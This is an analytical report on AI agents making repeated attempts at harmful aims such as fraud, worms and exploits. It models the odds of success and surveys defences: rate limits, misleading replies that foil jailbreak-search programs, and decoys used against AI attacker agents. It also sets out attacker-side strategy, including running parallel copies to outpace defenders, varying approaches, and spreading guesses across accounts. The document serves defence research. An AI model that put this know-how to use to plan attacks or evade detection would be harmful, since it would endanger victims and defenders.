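Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a similar example from software. In a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing faults in the code. Such proofs used to take a lot of work; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

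These proofs settle narrow questions. For one library, they show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or show that the library does what its users need. Someone still has to choose which properties matter and state them correctly, and the proof checker can't confirm that they have. Agents seem weaker at this part, judging by their unsuccessful test designs for METR.

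Agents are also getting better at work that only people can judge. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the index's launch did so on 2.5%.

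In the improved setup, a second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The models and their tools changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from this review. Most projects still fell short of professional quality.

The two readings are partly compatible. Agents can improve quickly at open-ended work and even faster at verifiable work, which would widen the gap between the two. Nobody has yet measured this well. A fair test would follow the same models over time on pairs of tasks that need similar skill and take people equally long, where only one task in each pair has an automatic check.

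The evidence so far supports a modest version of the first reading. Agents can build strong checks when someone can state the goal precisely, but they are still poor judges of whether a goal is worth pursuing or a piece of research is good enough. A better model may still succeed at open-ended work by getting it right on an early attempt. Epoch AI had to drop a basic chart-making task from its tests when Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

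### Home-made checks for harmful aims

Producing a working exploit is the easiest harmful aim to check, and agents already check exploits by running them on copies of the target. Formal proof helps an attacker less than a defender, because an attacker needs only one working exploit. A defender wants to know that no exploit of a certain kind exists, which a proof can establish but a finite number of tests can't.

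Influence is much harder to check. An agent can ask a thousand simulated readers whether a message changed their minds, but one language model generates all their answers. If the model overestimates how persuasive an argument is, most of the simulated readers may be persuaded by it, just as most of the judges accepted the same wrong answers in mathematics. Asking a thousand simulated readers could then give the agent no more information than asking ten.

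A campaign might get a better judge by training one on real people's reactions, much as Qwen3-14B learned from scientists' ratings. That would take many honest responses, and the judge would learn what people say about a message, which may differ from how they later vote. Audiences and events also change, so the judge could go out of date before the campaign ends.

Even a mediocre check that an agent builds itself can be valuable if the agent uses it to choose what to test in the real world. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts succeed and each real result takes three weeks. The agent can make 17 real attempts in a year, which give it only a 16% chance of at least one success. Now suppose it can also generate many candidate attempts quickly and run them through a simulation that passes 90% of those that would work and 10% of those that would not. About 8% of the candidates that pass would work,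 so if the agent chooses its 17 real attempts only from these, its chance of at least one success rises to 77%.

This calculation assumes that the agent can try again after any failure and that the simulation's errors are independent. If the simulation has a systematic flaw, the agent may use all 17 real attempts on variations of the same bad idea.

The agent also needs real results to know how good its simulation is. To be 95% confident that the simulation wrongly passes fewer than 10% of failures, it would need about 29 real failures, all of which the simulation had rejected. At three weeks each, that would take about 20 months. Records of other people's attempts could shorten the wait. Fraud leaves many records of what worked and what didn't, but the public record of concealment consists mostly of operations that investigators found. An agent could learn from it how others were caught,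 but not how many were never noticed.

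## Can repeated attempts succeed when the agent cannot tell which one worked?

An agent that gets no feedback from the world and has no good way to check its own results can still make as many attempts as its resources allow. If a successful attempt does its harm without anyone having to recognise it, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts works is still 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any single attempt works. Retrying can therefore help without a success signal, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

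### When a success needs no follow-up

Suppose a fraudster messages a million people a link to a fake shop that takes payments automatically. If one recipient in 100,000 pays, the fraudster can expect about ten payments and is almost certain to get at least one. The fraudster doesn't need to know in advance who will pay, or to check any results until the money has arrived.

This works because each message takes little effort to send. An agent that can't tell which attempt worked can't stop at its first success, so it has to make every attempt it planned.

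Each attempt also has to be complete, which takes far more work for a long plan than for a single message. In the earlier example of 32 steps, each with an 80% chance of success, a blind agent would need about 3,800 full runs, or 121,000 steps in total, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The attempts must also be reasonably independent, or they may all fail for the same reason. Later steps must not depend on knowing which attempt worked.

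A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can meet all these conditions. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They attribute this speed to each copy trying new addresses as fast as its computer and connection allowed, without waiting for responses to find out which attempts had worked.

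### Where the signal becomes necessary again

Many frauds need more than one message. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analyses schemes in which the fraudster has to spend time on everyone who replies. Let v be the share of targets who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

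v > C/(G + C)

If C is practically zero, as it is for bulk email, any v above zero is enough. When C is not negligible and 1% of targets would pay, the gain from each one who pays must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. A fraudster who can't meet that condition needs some way to tell good prospects from bad ones.

Herley suggests that this is why some fraudsters tell implausible stories. Most people delete the message, so those who reply are unusually likely to pay. The table gives an invented example in which each payment is $2,000.

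| | Plausible story | Implausible story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who would pay | 100 | 50 |
| Result if each conversation costs $50 | $300,000 loss | $75,000 profit |
| Result if each conversation costs $1 | $190,000 profit | $99,500 profit |

When each conversation costs $50, the fraudster needs the implausible story to screen out people who won't pay. If an AI agent could hold the same conversations for $1 each, the plausible story would earn more, and the fraudster could pursue everyone. Cheaper conversations therefore make blind repetition practical for more kinds of fraud.

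A signal is also necessary when someone has to act on a success. A thief who steals millions of passwords earns nothing from any of them until someone logs in, finds money in the account and moves it out. Herley points out that emptying bank accounts requires recruiting and managing people to receive the money. That takes effort for each account, so the thief has to know which passwords work.

### Failures that end the campaign

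Blind repetition also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the agent free to make the next one. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends the whole campaign with probability d, and otherwise leaves no trace. (Here d is a share of all attempts, not only of failures.) Let P be the chance that the agent eventually succeeds. It either succeeds on the first attempt or, with probability 1 − p − d, is back where it began. So P = p + (1 − p − d)P, which gives

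P = p/(p + d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, the agent eventually succeeds 17% of the time. The campaign lasts about 17 attempts on average, so the agent rarely reaches the 300 it would need. With d = 0.1%, it succeeds 91% of the time. The chance of eventual success depends only on the ratio of p to d, so a defender gains as much by halving p as by doubling d. The formula resembles the one for the precision ceiling because a terminal failure and a wrong acceptance both end the search without a success.

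Even a perfect success signal can't raise this limit, because it arrives after the agent has already risked being caught, and it can't restart a campaign that has ended. If the harm is immediate and irreversible, an agent that keeps trying without seeing any results has exactly the same chance of success as one that sees every result.

The signal does help if being caught later would undo the success, as when a bank reverses an earlier transfer. An agent that recognises its success can stop taking risks, while a blind agent has to choose the number of attempts in advance and risks being caught on any of them. With p = 1% and d = 0.1%, the blind agent does best with about 240 attempts, which give it a 72% chance of lasting success, compared with 91% for an agent that can stop. With d = 5%, the chances fall to 7% and 17%.

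Rehearsal can raise the limit, because a failure on a private copy of the target alerts nobody. If an agent practises until its real attempts succeed 50% of the time instead of 1%, its chance of eventual success rises from 17% to 91%, even though d is still 5%. But a simulation without active defenders, like those AISI used, can't show whether anyone would notice the attack.

### Many copies at once

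An AI developer or attacker can run many copies of an agent at the same time. Three hundred attempts of three weeks each then take three weeks instead of 17 years. The copies can't learn from one another's results in that time, but blind repetition doesn't require them to.

Running copies in parallel also weakens the limit set by terminal failures. Being caught prevents later attempts, but it can't prevent attempts that have already finished. Suppose that the copies work in groups, and that the defender responds to a detected attempt only after the whole group has finished. With p = 1%, d = 5% and harm that takes effect at once, the chance of eventual success depends on the size of the group:

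| Attempts completed before the defender can respond | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 41% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 95% |

Slammer is an extreme case. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) concludes that the worm spread too quickly for any human response.

The table assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested several agents that ran on a small model, using a simulated records service. In one trial, the agents sent 90 requests to export the protected records, all to a type of address that didn't exist, so they achieved no more than a single request would have.

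A shared weakness can greatly reduce the value of extra copies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agents' approach is worthless, and a 50% chance that each attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is only about 50%, compared with 95% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. An agent that saw 300 failures would probably change its approach, but a blind agent can't see them. Its best protection is to vary its approach from the start. If it divides the 300 attempts equally among five approaches, each with an independent 50% chance of being worthless, its chance of at least one success rises to 88%.

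One copy's failure can also lead to the others being stopped, if the defender learns from it. In the same trial, Ghifiardi's service cut off three of the five attacking agents 39 to 59 seconds after showing them a fake key, because they tried to use it. The other two kept their access. If the defender had instead used the first failure to find and fix a weakness that all the copies relied on, it would have stopped every copy at once, including those it hadn't noticed.

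### Fewer attempts and less useful feedback

A simple way to limit retrying is to allow only a few attempts. If an account locks after five wrong guesses and each guess has a 1% chance of being right, an attacker has about a 5% chance of getting into that account. But an attacker who doesn't care which account they enter can make five guesses at each of 60 accounts, which gives about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. To prevent this, the defender has to count failures across all accounts, which is harder if the attempts appear to come from many different people.

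Faster detection reduces the number of attempts that finish before the defender responds. In the table above, cutting that number from 100 to 10 lowers the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 21%. Mass fraud still benefits from slow detection. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured the life cycle of large phishing campaigns, which use fake messages and websites to steal information, and found that gaps in detection let them reach many victims every day.

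Defenders can also make failures harder to recognise. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) studied programs that search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. These programs try many prompts and use a second model to judge which ones worked. A standard refusal is easy to recognise, so the judge makes few mistakes and the program can keep searching until a prompt gets through. Soosahabi and Namsani replaced the refusals with replies that sounded cooperative but contained nothing harmful.

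Their formula for the attacker's highest possible success rate is the same as the precision ceiling. Suppose 1% of prompts get past the defence and the rest get misleading replies. If the attacker's judge recognises every real success but also mistakes half of the misleading replies for successes, only about 2% of the prompts it accepts worked.

When the defence gave clear refusals, the attack program GPTFuzz found a real jailbreak for 10 of 50 harmful requests on each of two target models. When the defence gave misleading replies, GPTFuzz reported success on 48 of the 50 requests on each model, but it found no real jailbreaks on one model and one on the other. It also stopped sooner, after about 7 attempts on average instead of 34 or more. A second program, PAIR, found five real jailbreaks on each model when the refusals were clear and none when the replies were misleading.

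An attacker can weaken this defence by checking more of the apparent successes. In the example with a 2% ceiling, a person who checked ten of them would find a real one 18% of the time. Soosahabi and Namsani also exclude cases where the attacker can directly and easily verify every attempt, such as by trying a stolen key. Misleading replies therefore work best when the attacker's success was already hard to judge.

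### Decoys and human attackers

Decoys, including fake files and passwords, can mislead an attacker even when real successes are easy to verify. The Tularosa Study tested decoys on professional security testers, who each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of them. Every copy had 50 real computers, and 60 of the testers also faced 50 decoys. About half of the testers, with and without decoys, were told in advance that the network might contain deception.

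Testers with no decoys and no warning reported 8.4 successful exploits on average. Those who faced decoys reported 2.3 without a warning and 1.9 with one. In the groups with decoys, more than half of the commands that named a particular computer named at least one decoy.

These decoys answered scans almost like real computers, but every exploit against them failed. The testers saw no false successes, but they couldn't tell whether the target, the exploit or their own technique was at fault. Those who had no warning seem to have responded by retrying. One well-known exploit produced 3,015 failure messages in their group, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other three groups. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it fits earlier pilot studies in which testers blamed their tools or themselves for such failures.

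The warning didn't help testers avoid the decoys. Warned testers set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. Some testers whose network had no decoys blamed them anyway, including one who wrote that the network "was filled with deception."

Every tester who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real computer. If a defender had cut off each tester at the first alert, none of those exploits would have happened. But the study had no live defenders, and the testers faced no real consequences for being noticed. They also had only one day for work that over half of them said normally takes a week or more. Real attackers might be more careful, though more realistic decoys might fool them more often.

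### Decoys and AI attackers

The evidence on AI attackers is newer and varies with the type of decoy. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that fixed decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of AI agents' steps on average. They then built a system that adds new fake files and records in response to what the attacker does. In tests with four attacking models on 15 web applications, half of the agents' actions went to these decoys. Of the agents' reports that they had finished, 89.5% relied on evidence from the decoys. No agent exploited a real application within three tries.

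Fixed decoys can work much better if using one cuts the attacker off from the real system. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) had a model read each application's source code and plan decoys for it in advance. When a visitor used a decoy or attacked a likely weak point, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

| Attacker and tasks | Real applications compromised without the defence | With the defence |
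|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies used in 2026. None of its recorded defended runs on the first set of tasks compromised a real application, but nine of the 40 runs were invalid or never started.

ARTEX's exploits still worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The agent therefore couldn't tell from a working exploit whether it had broken into the original or the copy. Retrying wouldn't have helped, because every further request from the same visitor went to the copy.

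The defence depends on recognising the attacker early and keeping track of it. On the 40 tasks, the router typically identified ARTEX after six requests, or 27 seconds. Each attacker in the experiment had its own connection, so the router never had to work out which requests belonged together. The router would treat an attacker who returned under a new identity as an ordinary visitor again. Roh and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the identified attacker would work as well, and they kept only one run for each task and setup.

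Ghifiardi compared decoys with an ordinary repair, using a simulated service that leaked a real key. A small model stole the protected records in all 20 trials when the leak was open, but in none when the leak was closed or when a fake key replaced the real one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than the repair did, but it also allowed the service to detect the attacker and cut it off in 19 of the 20 trials.

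The position of the decoy mattered too. In an earlier test, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and placed decoys elsewhere. The agent ignored the decoys in both runs and took the records within six requests. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that agents can also recognise some known decoys when told what to look for.

Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it and lost its access. People who know their own systems have little reason to touch a decoy, but an AI agent may pick up any password that looks useful. A defender who responds automatically to every alert will therefore sometimes shut out legitimate agents. Ghifiardi's service limited the damage by blocking each client for only 15 minutes.
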